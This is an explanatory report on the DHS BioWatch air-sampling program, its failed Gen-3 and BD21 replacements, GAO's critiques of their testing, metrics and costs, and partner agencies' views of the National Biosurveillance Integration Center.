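DHS relied on computer simulation for this step. Modelers choose an agent, a release point, an amount and the weather, and calculate how the cloud spreads. They compare the concentration at each collector with the detector's limit of detection to decide whether the network would have detected the attack. They also estimate how many people would become infected, using an assumed infectious dose. They repeat the simulation many times to estimate how often the network would detect an attack. DHS officials told GAO that such studies supported their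 claim about attacks with 10,000 casualties.

GAO found that the studies had other purposes. Sandia National Laboratories, an Energy Department laboratory, had worked with other laboratories to compare hypothetical networks, such as one with a few sensitive detectors and one with many less sensitive ones. Its researchers placed the collectors in the best locations rather than the actual ones, tried a range of assumed sensitivities, and drew no conclusion about Gen-2. DHS used a separate set of studies to decide where to put collectors. Those included a measured sensitivity, but only for one agent and from a 2004 test. An internal DHS analysis had noted in 2013 that the system in that test differed from the deployed one.

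The assumed infectious doses add more uncertainty. For anthrax, scientists have to estimate the dose from experiments on other primates, and Sandia's researchers used single values that DHS gave them. GAO explained that if anthrax is more infectious than DHS assumed, a smaller cloud, which is harder to detect, can make 10,000 people ill, so the simulations would overstate how well BioWatch detects catastrophic attacks. They would understate it if anthrax is less infectious. DHS can't easily remove this uncertainty, but it could have reported how much the results change with the dose.

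### Two ways to score a network

Two DHS offices disagreed about how to turn thousands of detected and missed attacks into one score, a choice that even a perfect simulation would not settle. GAO told a House subcommittee in June 2014 that the Office of Health Affairs, which then ran BioWatch, and the Science and Technology Directorate had both hired Sandia to do similar studies of the planned Gen-3 detector. The Office of Health Affairs asked for the "fraction of population covered" because it relates directly to public health, while the Science and Technology Directorate preferred the "probability of detection." The program also used fraction of population covered for Gen-2, where it is also called "fraction of population protected," or Fp.

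In simplified form, with Pd for the probability of detection:

Pd = attacks detected / attacks simulated

Fp = people infected in the detected attacks / people infected in all simulated attacks

Fp thus gives more weight to attacks that infect more people. In an invented example, a city faces ten equally likely simulated attacks. One infects 500,000 people and the other nine infect 15,000 each, for a total of 635,000.

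| Network | Attacks it detects | Pd | Fp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The largest one only | 10% | 79% |
| B | The nine smaller ones only | 90% | 21% |

All ten attacks are catastrophic by DHS's definition, and network A misses nine of them. An official who heard only that it "covers 79 percent of the population" might believe that it detects most catastrophic attacks. Network A still isn't a foolish choice, because about four in five of the victims would be in the one attack it detects. Pd measures how likely officials are to know about an attack, while Fp measures the share of victims who might benefit from a warning. Network A is also the more realistic of the two networks, since larger clouds are easier to detect. Whenever that is so, Fp will be at least as high as Pd for the same set of attacks.

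GAO objected that DHS had stated its goal in terms of attacks causing more than 10,000 casualties, and that only Pd for attacks of that size directly measures performance against that goal. When GAO asked how a particular value of Fp would show which attacks the system could detect, DHS officials declined to explain.

DHS then asked the Argonne, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories for an alternative measure. They proposed measuring the probability of detecting an attack that infects more than 10,000 people. Walter told the National Academies workshop that this measure and Fp gave nearly identical results in four outdoor areas. Walter said the new measure was useless for indoor sites, because an attack that large would contaminate the whole building and any arrangement of collectors would detect it. BioWatch decided to report both measures outdoors and to keep using Fp indoors.

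This work suggests that the choice of measure mattered less in those four areas than in the invented example. It doesn't show whether either score was accurate, because both depend on the same assumptions about wind, infectious dose and the detector's sensitivity. It also didn't set a minimum score for the system. The laboratories concluded that neither measure fully captures BioWatch's purpose, which is to reduce casualties and economic and social damage.

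### The dispute over realistic testing

Walter defended the program at the same workshop. He said that four independent tests had covered every component and proved the system reliable, and that the program already knew about the uncertainties GAO had "discovered." He thought GAO had called BioWatch unreliable because DHS had never tested it against a live agent in a real city, which would be an act of bioterrorism. He offered to run a more definitive test if anyone could devise one.

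GAO had asked for requirements, for simulants that come closer to real conditions, and for a written account of the uncertainties. It had not asked for a live release, which Walter was right to say is out of the question. Walter also said that the models for placing collectors used data from the Dugway tests, which contradicts GAO's finding about the 2004 test. He may have been describing newer work, but he told the workshop that BioWatch would use the Dugway values, with confidence intervals, where possible, which implies that it had not yet done so throughout.

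The program's staff had a better argument, based on field results. In 2015, tularemia increased in one BioWatch area, and the collectors there produced several actionable results for the bacterium. Walter argued that a system able to detect an organism from an outbreak spread by ticks and other animals must be sensitive in real city air. Unlike the chamber tests, this evidence comes from real conditions, but Mark Buttner of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, pointed out that nobody knew how much of the organism was in the air or where it came from. The results therefore show that Gen-2 can work outdoors but don't establish its limit of detection.

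Kathryn Brinsfield, who then led the Office of Health Affairs, asked the experts what test would be good enough, given that a perfect one was impossible. Roger Pollok of San Antonio's health department suggested a fluorescent powder that behaves like anthrax spores. John Vitko, who moderated a session, doubted that refining the detector was the best use of money, since some of the largest uncertainties came from modeling how air moves. Timothy Persons, GAO's chief scientist, returned to the missing requirement. If DHS says the system is good, he asked, "what is the threshold of good?" GAO had the stronger case on this point, because even an excellent test can't settle whether a system is good enough unless the program has decided beforehand what result it needs. Once it has decided, it can accept a crude test.

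### BioWatch as a preparedness network

Local officials at the workshop were much less interested in limits of detection. Pollok said San Antonio had high confidence in the program and wanted it to be larger. He treated a BioWatch result as one piece of information to weigh alongside calls to hospitals, reports of notifiable diseases and known threats. Wendy Smith of Georgia's health department recalled that in the early days her state had no plan for responding to an actionable result. Buttner said Las Vegas had gone from almost no interest to nearly complete support after the program's staff came to explain BioWatch to a new health officer.

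Others credited BioWatch with teaching public health, police, emergency and intelligence officials to make joint decisions on weak evidence. Gerald Parker of Texas A&M University called it one of the best examples of a technology that had produced such cooperation. Matthew Davenport of the Science and Technology Directorate described the resulting protocols as a "huge benefit." GAO's audit was not designed to measure this achievement. Persons said that GAO had not evaluated what frontline health officials thought of the program and had asked "a simple engineering question."

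But most of the people making this argument worked for the program or for places that received its money, and none of them compared BioWatch with paying for the same exercises, laboratories and planning without the collectors. The collectors may be necessary, because daily samples give officials a reason to keep meeting. Parker himself thought the cooperation would disappear if the program failed to get the technology right. James Lambert, a risk researcher at the University of Virginia, guessed that detection technology supplies only 5 to 10 percent of the country's ability to keep an attack below 10,000 casualties, and that intelligence and deterrence contribute more. If he is right, better detectors would add little, and the cost of the ones DHS has is harder to justify.

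The DHS Office of Inspector General's 2021 review, *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch*, also cast doubt on the network's preparedness, the benefit its defenders cite most. The review made four recommendations, and the CWMD Office accepted all of them. One, as WRAL TechWire quoted it, was to conduct routine full-scale exercises and share the reports on them with everyone involved. That recommendation was still open in May 2024.

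### What became of the recommendations

GAO advised DHS in 2015 not to upgrade Gen-2 until it had written performance requirements, tested the system against them and produced a full account of the uncertainties. It also asked DHS to follow good testing practice in any future upgrade. DHS agreed to all the recommendations but disputed the findings behind them. It gave the completion date for the requirements and the comparison with them as "to be determined" and promised the account of uncertainties by April 30, 2016.

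Buttner objected that DHS could improve the system while measuring its capabilities. That would be reasonable for cheap changes, but the value of most upgrades depends on the answer to GAO's question. Faster results, for instance, help only in attacks that the system detects. In the same month as GAO's report, the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, led by former senator Joseph Lieberman and former DHS secretary Tom Ridge, called instead for a new environmental detection system to replace BioWatch.

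The Inspector General's 2021 review also examined whether DHS was looking in the right places for the right organisms. It criticized BioWatch for operating in only 22 states. An attacker who wanted 10,000 casualties would probably choose a large city, and BioWatch covers most of the largest, so this gap matters less than the number of states suggests. A more serious criticism was that DHS had not updated its list of target organisms to reflect its own 2017 threat assessment, according to WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities. The Inspector General also found 13 instances, in five areas, in which vandalism, tampering or theft prevented the collection of samples. That is very few compared with 235,000 filters a year, but an attacker could tamper with a collector on purpose, so the average loss understates the risk. The recommendation on risk assessments, which would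 have made DHS check its coverage against its mission, was still open in April 2024.

As of September 2025, GAO listed its recommendation on requirements, testing and uncertainty as "Closed – Not Implemented." It acknowledged that DHS had sponsored workshops and laboratory studies but did not believe they met the recommendation's intent. DHS had planned to address the recommendation through its next replacement program, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21). That plan could give a new detector proper requirements, but it would leave the existing detector's performance as uncertain as before.

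GAO closed the recommendation on testing practice as implemented. DHS had revised its guidance so that programs test more early on. It had also tested a proposed BioWatch upgrade end to end with simulants, then cancelled the upgrade in 2018 because it was neither technically feasible nor affordable. So DHS could run a more realistic test and act on a disappointing result when deciding whether to buy a new system.

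## The attempts to replace BioWatch

DHS began work on an automatic successor to BioWatch in September 2003, within months of installing the first collectors. Its Science and Technology Directorate invited companies to develop a machine that would draw in air, run the PCR tests itself and send the results to health officials over a network. This effort became Gen-3, but neither it nor the next design, BD21, replaced the filters. As of 2026, the directorate is planning another attempt.

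According to GAO, each automatic Gen-3 detector would test the air eight times a day and report within six hours, whereas Gen-2 takes 12 to 36. The difference matters most indoors. In a subway station, for example, new passengers arrive all day, so a morning release could infect many more people before an operator collected the filter. DHS also expected to save on labor, because nobody would have to drive to each site every day and laboratories would process far fewer samples.

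### Two prototypes

DHS tested two machines, M-BAND and NG-ADS. M-BAND grew out of the 2003 invitation. NG-ADS descended from a detector that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had built with private companies. DHS at first wanted that detector as a stopgap until Gen-3 was ready. It fielded a prototype in 2007, and in February 2008 it asked Congress for money to buy 150 automated sensors. That October it concluded that the stopgap needed nearly as much testing as M-BAND, so it decided to test both together. Congressional appropriators wanted competitive bidding. Five companies bid, and DHS gave contracts to the makers of M-BAND and NG-ADS.

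The tests ran from May 2010 to June 2011. At Edgewood Chemical Biological Center in Maryland, the air collector in NG-ADS captured a smaller share of particles than expected, and its maker planned an engineering change. At Los Alamos, the NG-ADS assays performed about as well as Gen-2's, with one exception in sensitivity. M-BAND dropped out at this stage because it produced false positives and false negatives.

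Dugway Proving Ground then tested the analytical part of NG-ADS on samples spiked with live agents. It needed significantly more organisms for a positive result than its maker had predicted. When Dugway put the whole machine in a chamber, it was less sensitive than expected to every agent tested. Finally, 12 machines ran for about 14 weeks at indoor and outdoor sites in Chicago. GAO compared the results with five requirements that DHS had set in 2009 and described as non-negotiable.

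| Requirement | Level set in 2009 | Result for NG-ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Agents detected | All five BioWatch agents | Four; legal restrictions prevented a test of the fifth |
| Sensitivity | 60 particles per cubic meter of air | Failed by orders of magnitude |
| Time to a result | 6 hours | Met |
| Availability | Working 95% of the time | Met, at 98% |
| False positives | At most 1 in 10 million | Too few tests to tell |

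The availability figure made the system look more reliable than it was. In Chicago, it failed once every 4.5 days on average. A machine that breaks down that often can still work 98 percent of the time if a technician fixes it within about two hours, and the repairs were relatively easy. But DHS planned to install 2,322 detectors, and if each had failed at the Chicago rate, technicians would have had to make more than 500 repairs a day. The independent group that ran the field test concluded that this much maintenance would be too burdensome and expensive in the long run.

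The limit on false positives was impractical to test. To be 95 percent confident that an error rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million, a tester needs about 30 million correct negatives in a row. The program estimated that this would take 33.5 years of operation. The laboratories ran only 15 to 20 trials per agent, and even 20 error-free results in a row would rule out only error rates above about 14 percent.

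DHS also never said what the limit applied to, as the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council committee had pointed out. The planned network could have met it and still produced one false positive every year and a half if it applied to each round of testing, or three or four a year if it applied separately to each of the five agents. Either rate would be far below the 31 actionable results of 2007. But NG-ADS distinguished target organisms from their relatives only about as well as Gen-2 did, and the planned network would have run about 31 times as many tests a day, so the harmless bacteria that had set off Gen-2 might well have set off Gen-3 more often.

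### "Worked well"

In the second half of 2011, Bob Hooks, a deputy assistant secretary in the Office of Health Affairs, told Defense Daily that all indications from the field test were that the system had "worked well." But he was not ready to call the test "unequivocally" successful until analysts had finished with the results. He expected to ask the department's acquisition board that autumn to approve trials in four cities.

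His description is defensible if it refers only to Chicago. Hooks had told Defense Daily that the test there was meant to show whether the machines were reliable, available and easy to maintain in different conditions. The independent evaluators also judged NG-ADS suitable for BioWatch, with two caveats, the maintenance and the lack of a full test of the computer network meant to carry the results. The Chicago test could not show whether the machines would detect an attack, because nobody could release the real agents there. The Dugway chamber test did address that question, and by August 2011 the program had asked to postpone the September board meeting because of the sensitivity results. Someone told only that the system had worked well would not have known that it had missed its sensitivity requirement by orders of magnitude.

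The Chicago test also exposed a weakness in the earlier laboratory tests. Detectors on underground subway platforms malfunctioned more often than the others, possibly because of metallic dust from train brakes. Researchers at Dugway had checked for interference by adding material washed from used BioWatch filters and had found no problem. But DHS had not told them where the filters came from, and the washings were pooled, so any brake dust was heavily diluted. GAO concluded that testing specific contaminants at realistic concentrations might have revealed the problem much earlier.

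### A solution chosen before the need

GAO's 2012 audit focused mainly on how DHS had decided to buy the machines. Under the department's rules, a program first writes a mission needs statement, which describes a gap in the department's abilities without naming a product to fill it. The program then compares the costs, benefits and risks of at least three ways to fill the gap, and an independent body should carry out the comparison. Senior officials review the case after each step.

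With Gen-3, DHS chose a solution before it had justified the need. Its March 2008 planning guidance called for an automatic detector in all major cities that would give warning in under six hours and cut the operating cost per site by more than half. Program staff finished the mission needs statement in October 2009, weeks before the board met to approve the purchase. The department had moved that meeting up by 14 months, which left the staff about six weeks to write papers that would normally take at least eight months. They told GAO they knew the statement did not reflect a systematic effort to justify the need, but that the department had directed them to proceed because everyone already agreed on the solution.

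The comparison of alternatives had the same defect. It considered only two options, automatic detectors and Gen-2 with filters collected every eight hours. The planning guidance required a warning in under six hours, which the second option could not provide. The program's own staff wrote the comparison without analyzing benefits, and later acknowledged that a mixture of both technologies might have been more cost-effective.

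DHS based the sensitivity requirement for NG-ADS, 60 particles per cubic meter, on what it thought the technology could theoretically achieve, not on an estimate of how many lives a given sensitivity would save. When NG-ADS fell short, nobody could say whether the shortfall mattered, so DHS had to commission a study from Sandia National Laboratories, which took until January 2012. Program officials said the study confirmed that they could relax the requirement without much effect on public health.

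GAO was not satisfied with the relaxed sensitivity figure, because DHS had derived it by asking how much less sensitive than Gen-2 a faster detector could be while still protecting as many people. DHS replied that it had linked the change to casualties. But DHS had never established which attacks Gen-2 could detect, so matching Gen-2's benefits did not mean meeting a known need.

DHS had some excuse. Officials described strong pressure after the 2001 attacks to improve the first detectors quickly, and the department's acquisition rules were still new. The directive that set out the current process dated from November 2008, when Gen-3 was already under way, and officials said many other programs had the same difficulty. But the older rules also required DHS to state a need before choosing a solution. When the Deputy Secretary approved Gen-3 in October 2009, the new directive had been in force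 for almost a year, and the department noted in its own decision memo that three required documents were missing, including an estimate of the full cost.

### What Gen-3 would have cost

Most accounts of the program mention that the estimated cost rose from $2.1 billion to $5.8 billion. These two numbers measure different things.

| Estimate | Amount | Costs counted through | Chance that the real cost would be no higher |
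|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | $2.1 billion | 2020 | Not calculated |
| June 2011, single best figure | $3.8 billion | 2028 | 28% |
| June 2011, middle | $4.5 billion | 2028 | 50% |
| June 2011, used for planning | $5.8 billion | 2028 | 80% |

The 2009 figure was a single estimate with no allowance for risk, based on experience with an early prototype. Its closest equivalent in 2011 is $3.8 billion, so on a comparable basis the estimate rose by about 80 percent, not 180 percent, and part of that increase reflects eight more years of costs. The remaining $2 billion of the increase is an allowance for risk, which DHS should have included from the start. The increase is therefore better evidence of a poor first estimate than of a program out of control. DHS had spent only about $0.1 billion of the $5.8 billion, and most of the rest was for operating the detectors once installed.

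Operating costs were a bigger problem for Gen-3. GAO compared the two systems in 2010 dollars.

| | Gen-2 | Gen-3 as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Collectors or detectors | 594 | 2,322 |
| Operating cost per year | $86.6 million | $363.6 million |
| Operating cost per unit per year | $146,000 | $157,000 |
| Cost per test | $400 | $54 |
| Share of US population covered | 21% | 33% |

When DHS compared the alternatives, it relied on the cost per test, by which Gen-3 was about seven times cheaper. Cost per test is a poor guide to value, because testing the same air eight times a day is not worth eight times as much as testing it once. The cost per unit is a better guide. DHS had aimed to cut the cost of each site by more than half, but it now estimated a slight increase.

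Gen-3 would have added 12 percentage points of population coverage for an extra $277 million a year, or about $23 million per point. Gen-2 was covering its 21 percent for about $4 million per point. This rough comparison, which the 2009 analysis lacked, understates Gen-3's value because some of the extra money would have bought faster warning for people BioWatch already covered. DHS had not estimated what that faster warning was worth.

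Press coverage sometimes overstated the expanded network's reach, which made it look like better value. Nextgov's *DHS defends acquisition plan for bioweapon detectors* (2012), citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that the network would monitor areas containing about 90 percent of the US population. In GAO's figures, 90 percent is the share of people covered within the BioWatch areas, and the national share is 33 percent.

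### From the 2012 audit to cancellation

GAO advised DHS to reconsider the need for Gen-3 and compare the alternatives properly before continuing. DHS agreed to do both but not to pause the program in the meantime. *Upgrade of faulty U.S. biodefense system opposed* (Willman, 2012) reported that Alexander Garza, the department's chief medical officer, had told a House subcommittee that deploying Gen-3 would be "imperative to saving lives." In September 2012 he told Congress that DHS would not halt its contracting work. A spokesman promised rigorous operational testing before any decision to deploy.

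In August 2012 the department's acquisition board let the program invite bids for the next round of tests but required it to come back before signing a contract. The board also ordered a new comparison of alternatives. This time DHS gave the work to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization that mainly serves the Pentagon. The institute finished in December 2013. According to GAO, DHS concluded from the study that there was no "overwhelming benefit to justify the cost of a full technology switch."

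DHS cancelled Gen-3 in a decision memo dated April 24, 2014. The memo made Gen-2 the official system and asked the Science and Technology Directorate to look for an affordable automatic detector or other improvements. DHS had not decided that the danger had passed. At a House subcommittee hearing on the decision in June, the chair noted that the Institute for Defense Analyses had found the threat of bioterrorism unchanged since 2001.

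Published figures for spending on Gen-3 differ. DHS told Congress that it had spent $61 million, according to Federal News Network, while members of the subcommittee said that Congress had appropriated about $100 million. A September 2012 *Los Angeles Times* article, quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2012), put spending on the new generation of sensors above $150 million. That total may include the directorate's work on M-BAND before 2007, which DHS left out of its Gen-3 accounts, but nobody has published an explanation of the difference. Even $150 million is less than 3 percent of the $5.8 billion that DHS would have committed itself to, so although planning was well advanced when the program was cancelled, most of the money had not been spent.

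### Gen-3 and the best practices for testing

In 2015 GAO compared the 2010 and 2011 tests with eight best practices it had developed with experts recruited through the National Academies. DHS fully followed one, partly followed six and did not follow the other.

DHS ignored the practice of involving the people who would use the system. Officials in the Office of Health Affairs relied on their own public health experts to write the technical requirements. They kept the cities informed through meetings and webinars and invited local officials to watch two of the tests. An official who had tested NG-ADS told GAO that it had taken months of training to understand the machines. Local officials might have raised that problem if DHS had consulted them before writing the requirements. They would also have had to act on the results. Program officials hoped they would trust a Gen-3 alarm enough to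 respond without waiting for a laboratory, which was a lot to ask after years of false alarms from Gen-2.

Several of the partial marks have similar causes. DHS carried out a formal risk assessment only after the tests had ended. It also had no enforced rules about changes during testing. One manufacturer repeatedly adjusted its assay chemistry and the software that identified agents, which caused delays and raised costs.

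Officials objected that these were not developmental tests. They said they had wanted only to learn what the market could offer and had planned stricter tests for the next phase. GAO pointed out that the test plan's stated goal was to evaluate the machines against the program's requirements. But the program did learn what the market could offer, and the results were accurate enough to justify stopping it.

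The tests also had strengths. Independent laboratories ran them, used both live and killed agents, and chose concentrations by a statistical method that gave reliable estimates from few trials. DHS had planned to run all the tests at once, but contract delays forced it to run them in sequence. Partly by luck, then, officials had a chance to drop M-BAND before paying for the later stages.

The only full mark GAO gave DHS was for learning from the tests. GAO also counted the cancellation in the department's favor because DHS had avoided the cost of a system that did not meet its requirements. DHS wrote down its own lessons as well, which were to document the reasons for rushing a purchase, record scientific disagreements it could not resolve, and involve state and local officials in writing requirements as early as possible.

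### BD21 and the search for anomalies

Gen-3 tested every sample for particular stretches of DNA. DHS instead planned for BD21's sensors to monitor airborne particles continuously, while software learned what was normal at each site and flagged anything unusual. Someone would collect a sample only after an alert, then test it with a portable device and later in a laboratory. The first warning might take minutes instead of hours, and the sensors would not need to run PCR around the clock.

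City air changes constantly, and in May 2021 GAO warned that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce signals in the same range as a biological agent. DHS hoped that the software would tell them apart, but nobody had used such software to detect biological attacks in a civilian city. In early 2019 the Los Angeles Times reported that DHS hoped to install as many as 9,000 sensors by 2025. If each one triggered falsely once a year, officials would have about 25 triggers to investigate every day. Follow-up tests would dismiss most of these, but somebody would still have to go out and collect a sample for each one.

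DHS already had reason for doubt when it set that target. According to the same article, testing at an Army facility in 2018 and use in earlier military operations had revealed critical problems with the devices' ability to detect the bacteria, viruses and toxins an attacker might use. As with Gen-3, DHS announced a network and a date before it knew whether the equipment worked.

GAO's 2021 audit focused on how DHS would judge whether BD21 was ready. In a technology readiness assessment, reviewers rate each important component on a scale from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in use. GAO found that DHS's guidance for these assessments lacked details that would make the results reliable, and it recommended that the department adopt established best practices and apply them to BD21.

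Gen-3 had already shown that ratings of a system's components can mislead. In August 2011 the Institute for Defense Analyses rated all but one of the components it assessed in NG-ADS at level 7, which is fairly mature. By then the complete machine had already fallen far short of its sensitivity requirement, and the reviewers could not rate the data network because it did not exist. The rules did not explain how to combine the component ratings into one for the whole system, and the reviewers reasonably declined to try. Somebody who saw only the ratings could easily have concluded that Gen-3 was nearly finished.

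BD21 did not replace the filters in any city. DHS paused the program, and Gen-2 was still in place when the 2025 target passed.

### The 2026 plans

The Science and Technology Directorate's new plans are more modest. They include a subway test site, a request for information (in which an agency asks companies what they can offer without promising to buy anything), and a prize for detection algorithms. The prize uses blinded validation, meaning competitors don't know which test cases contain a threat, so they can't tune their software to the answers.

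The subway site would address the most obvious error in the Gen-3 tests, which was putting machines in stations before finding out how brake dust affected them. It would also give algorithm developers data from one of the places where a fast detector would be most useful. Blinded validation would prevent manufacturers from tuning their products during the tests, as one manufacturer did in the Gen-3 tests. A prize can attract many approaches without committing DHS to a nationwide network, so a disappointing result would cost little.

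The plans do less to settle what DHS needs. A prize ranks the entries, but the best algorithm may still be too insensitive or raise too many false alarms to be useful. To judge that, DHS would need performance requirements, including a limit on false triggers, which it never wrote for Gen-2. A request for information can make the problem worse if DHS bases its requirements on the replies, because the requirements would then describe what companies can build. Gen-3's limit of 60 particles came about this way.

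An algorithm's high score on recorded data also would not show whether the sensors can run for months without repair or whether a city could respond quickly to a trigger. A test of a few thousand blinded cases can identify an algorithm that raises false alarms one time in 100, but it cannot verify a false alarm rate of one in a million, and a network of continuous sensors may need a rate closer to that. A long trial at the subway site would help, because months of ordinary air would provide many more attack-free cases.

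Getting a successful product to its users would also be difficult. In 2012 GAO found that the directorate had dozens of agreements to pass technology to other parts of DHS, but none had yet led to a technology in use. GAO reminded Congress of this when DHS moved the search for a successor to Gen-3 back to the directorate. BioWatch is now in FEMA, which has little history of developing detectors, so the people who run the new tests will again work for a different organization from those who would have to use the result.

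### Why the replacements failed

GAO and many members of Congress mainly blamed management. At the June 2014 hearing, the subcommittee's chair spoke of "a series of missteps spanning two administrations," and its senior Democrat complained that the basic documents had arrived nearly seven years after the acquisition began. Other DHS purchases support this view, such as the "virtual fence" on the border, which the department cancelled after auditors found poorly defined requirements and weak testing. But a perfect mission needs statement in 2007 would not have made NG-ADS more sensitive. DHS might have chosen a cheaper plan or discovered the problems sooner, but it would still have had no automatic detector that worked well in a subway.

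The second explanation is that the technology was not ready. Program officials told GAO that companies had never combined the necessary parts for this purpose, and the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council committee had warned in 2011 of significant scientific and technical hurdles. The test results, particularly the frequent breakdowns, support this explanation. The sensitivity results are harder to interpret, because NG-ADS failed a requirement that DHS later decided was unnecessarily strict, and nobody had established how sensitive a detector needed to be. The machine was not ready for the network DHS had planned, but the tests could not show whether it was good enough to save many lives in a smaller one, such as one covering a few large stations.

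There is less evidence that Congress caused the failures by withholding money. Tight budgets did matter, and the subcommittee's senior Democrat said they had "contributed significantly" to the cancellation. DHS described the decision as a matter of cost-effectiveness. But Congress had appropriated about $100 million for Gen-3, and DHS reported spending $61 million, so it had enough money for the tests it carried out. The remainder would not have covered the next phase, which DHS expected to cost $89 million over three years. The larger obstacle was the operating cost, roughly four times Gen-2's. DHS might have persuaded Congress to pay if it had demonstrated a large benefit, but its own analysis had not found one.

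Technical limits best explain why DHS had no automatic detector in 2014, but DHS took more than ten years to recognize those limits because it managed the work poorly. BD21 fits this account. DHS had by then revised its rules and written down its lessons from Gen-3, yet the BD21 sensors still had trouble distinguishing a threat from ordinary air, and DHS again announced a deployment date too early.

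The difficulty of building a detector is weak evidence of whether DHS could test somebody else's AI model. DHS's habit of choosing a solution before defining the need is more relevant, because evaluators of AI models must also decide in advance what result would count as dangerous. In DHS's favor, it commissioned independent tests of Gen-3 that found serious faults, and it eventually acted on the findings, although its leaders had publicly supported the program.

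## What partner agencies said of the National Biosurveillance Integration Center

Because NBIC has no detector to test, the evidence about it comes mainly from officials in the agencies that receive its reports. GAO interviewed such officials in 2009 and found widespread confusion about the center's purpose. In 2015 most of the agencies that specialize in tracking disease told GAO that NBIC did little to help them spot outbreaks. Most of the officials interviewed for GAO's *Biodefense* (2023) spoke well of its work. Opinion of NBIC has improved, but opinions are weak evidence that it gives earlier warning of outbreaks, which is what Congress created it to do.

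| | 2009 audit | 2015 audit | 2023 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 14 offices in 11 agencies | 19 agencies | 12 agencies, 2 associations |
| Other main evidence | Plans and meeting records | Survey of the same 19 agencies | NBIC's reader survey and email data |
| Agencies with staff at NBIC | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| NBIC's yearly budget | $8 million | $10–13 million | about $16 million |
| Recommendations | 2 | None | 1 |

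The audits used different methods, which limits how closely their numbers can be compared. The 2009 interviews were loosely structured and officials talked about whatever stood out to them, so more of them may have seen a problem than mentioned it. In 2015 the auditors asked every agency a standard set of questions. They also sorted the 19 agencies into 11 specialists that monitor disease as part of their mission, such as the CDC; five that hold useful data or expertise, such as the government's weather agency; and three that only use the information, such as the Department of Transportation. In 2023 they chose 12 agencies from those that sat on NBIC's working group, joined its calls, knew its reports or had lent it staff, which favored agencies already involved with the center.

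### From confusion to mild approval

Officials in 12 of the 14 offices interviewed in 2009 were unsure what they would gain by taking part or what NBIC was for. Some doubted that it did anything other agencies were not already doing. In seven offices, officials said a recent exercise and real outbreaks had added to their doubts. One group said NBIC had been unable to show it could add anything unique during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. In the exercise, some participants expected officials to bypass NBIC and go straight to the DHS National Operations Center, which already passed information between agencies around the clock.

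NBIC had caused some of this confusion. Officials in eight offices said they had raised concerns about its requests for data or staff and that NBIC had not followed up promptly or consistently. It had first asked agencies to lend scientists who could analyze data, and later said it would also accept senior officials who knew whom to contact. NBIC's managers were drafting a strategic plan that might have explained the center's purpose, but they considered it an internal document and did not intend to share it with the partners. The managers told GAO that they had often proposed solutions at interagency meetings and received no response.

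By 2015, eight of the 11 specialist agencies said that NBIC helped them identify biological events to little or no extent, while five of the eight other agencies said that it helped to a moderate extent. One agency with a supporting role praised a report on avian influenza that drew on the CDC and two parts of the Department of Agriculture. The report covered how the outbreak would affect the food supply, whether the virus might infect people, and what local officials knew. Congress had wanted NBIC to connect fields in this way.

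Such reports were apparently rare. Whatever their role, officials generally told GAO that NBIC did not produce new analysis, and one specialist agency complained that it did not "connect the dots" between different kinds of information. Ten of the 19 agencies said that NBIC did little or nothing to help them do their own surveillance. Four said it helped moderately, five said they couldn't judge, and none said it helped a great deal. Even so, officials in 12 or 13 agencies (GAO gives both figures) volunteered that NBIC had improved.

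In 2023, none of the officials interviewed had specific complaints about the quality of NBIC's reports, and staff at 11 of the 12 agencies read them routinely. The CDC's staff did not, and three other agencies said they did not treat the reports as a key source: the preparedness office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the Pentagon's medical intelligence center, and DHS's own Office of Health Security. Officials at three of these four agencies said they often knew about an outbreak before NBIC reported it.

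Some of the improvement since 2015 is probably real. Seven of the 12 agencies interviewed in 2023 had been among the 11 specialists of 2015, so specialists made up about 58 percent of both groups. In 2015, eight of the 11 had found NBIC of little or no help in identifying events, while in 2023 only three of the seven said they did not rely on it. But the questions differed. The 2023 interviews mostly asked about use and quality, and an official can read a daily email and find it accurate but still learn almost nothing from it.

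### Why NBIC ends up summarizing what others know

NBIC depends on information other organizations collect. Hospitals, laboratories and state health departments gather most of the data on human disease, and states pass some of it to the CDC. The Department of Agriculture has its own sources on livestock, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own on food. For early warning, NBIC most wants raw data from the first days of an outbreak, such as the codes hospitals enter for emergency room patients' complaints. These codes can show a jump in fevers before any laboratory has made a diagnosis.

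DHS can't order another department to provide such data. The 2007 law requires member agencies to use their "best efforts" to share information, but joining is voluntary. By October 2009 seven of 11 partner agencies had signed up. Only one had completed the security agreement also needed to transfer data. That agreement covered a single source on food safety, and the agency had not yet sent anything. Some signatories provided neither data nor staff, while three agencies that had not signed took part in meetings.

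The law may prevent even a willing agency from sharing data with NBIC. The CDC receives much of its data under agreements with states that limit how it may use the data, and federal privacy law adds further restrictions. In 2023 CDC officials said that renegotiating these agreements state by state so that NBIC could see the raw data was impractical. The CDC may share totals that don't identify patients, but its officials told GAO that removing identifying details from some data takes so long that the information is no longer useful for a response. The FDA is not allowed to share companies' confidential commercial information. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals, must follow the privacy rules for medical records.

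Agencies also had their own reasons for holding back data. One specialist agency feared that sharing data too widely would hurt agricultural trade or alarm the public about food. Another was wary because DHS enforces the law and the data might reach people who would misread them. In 2009, officials in five offices already doubted that NBIC would interpret their information correctly or check with them before circulating it. These worries are reasonable, since a false rumor of disease in cattle can close export markets within days.

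NBIC is left with public information and reports that the agencies have already finished. In 2009 more than 98 percent of its data came from open sources outside the federal government, mostly news. By 2015 five of 19 agencies said they shared raw data with it. An agency's finished report arrives after its experts have analyzed an outbreak and its managers have approved the text, which is usually too late for a first warning. When NBIC sends back a summary of the report, the specialists are reading their own findings, as officials at two agencies told GAO. Ten of the 11 specialist agencies also combined information from different fields without NBIC.

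The lack of useful reports in turn made cooperation harder to get. Doubt about NBIC's value was one reason that five of the offices interviewed in 2009 did not lend it staff, and without those experts NBIC's analysts were less able to tell the agencies anything new. One agency that had lent staff let the arrangement lapse, partly for lack of money and partly because it saw little benefit, though NBIC said the staff had helped it immeasurably. NBIC later began paying part of the cost of such liaisons, which was sensible because it got most of the benefit.

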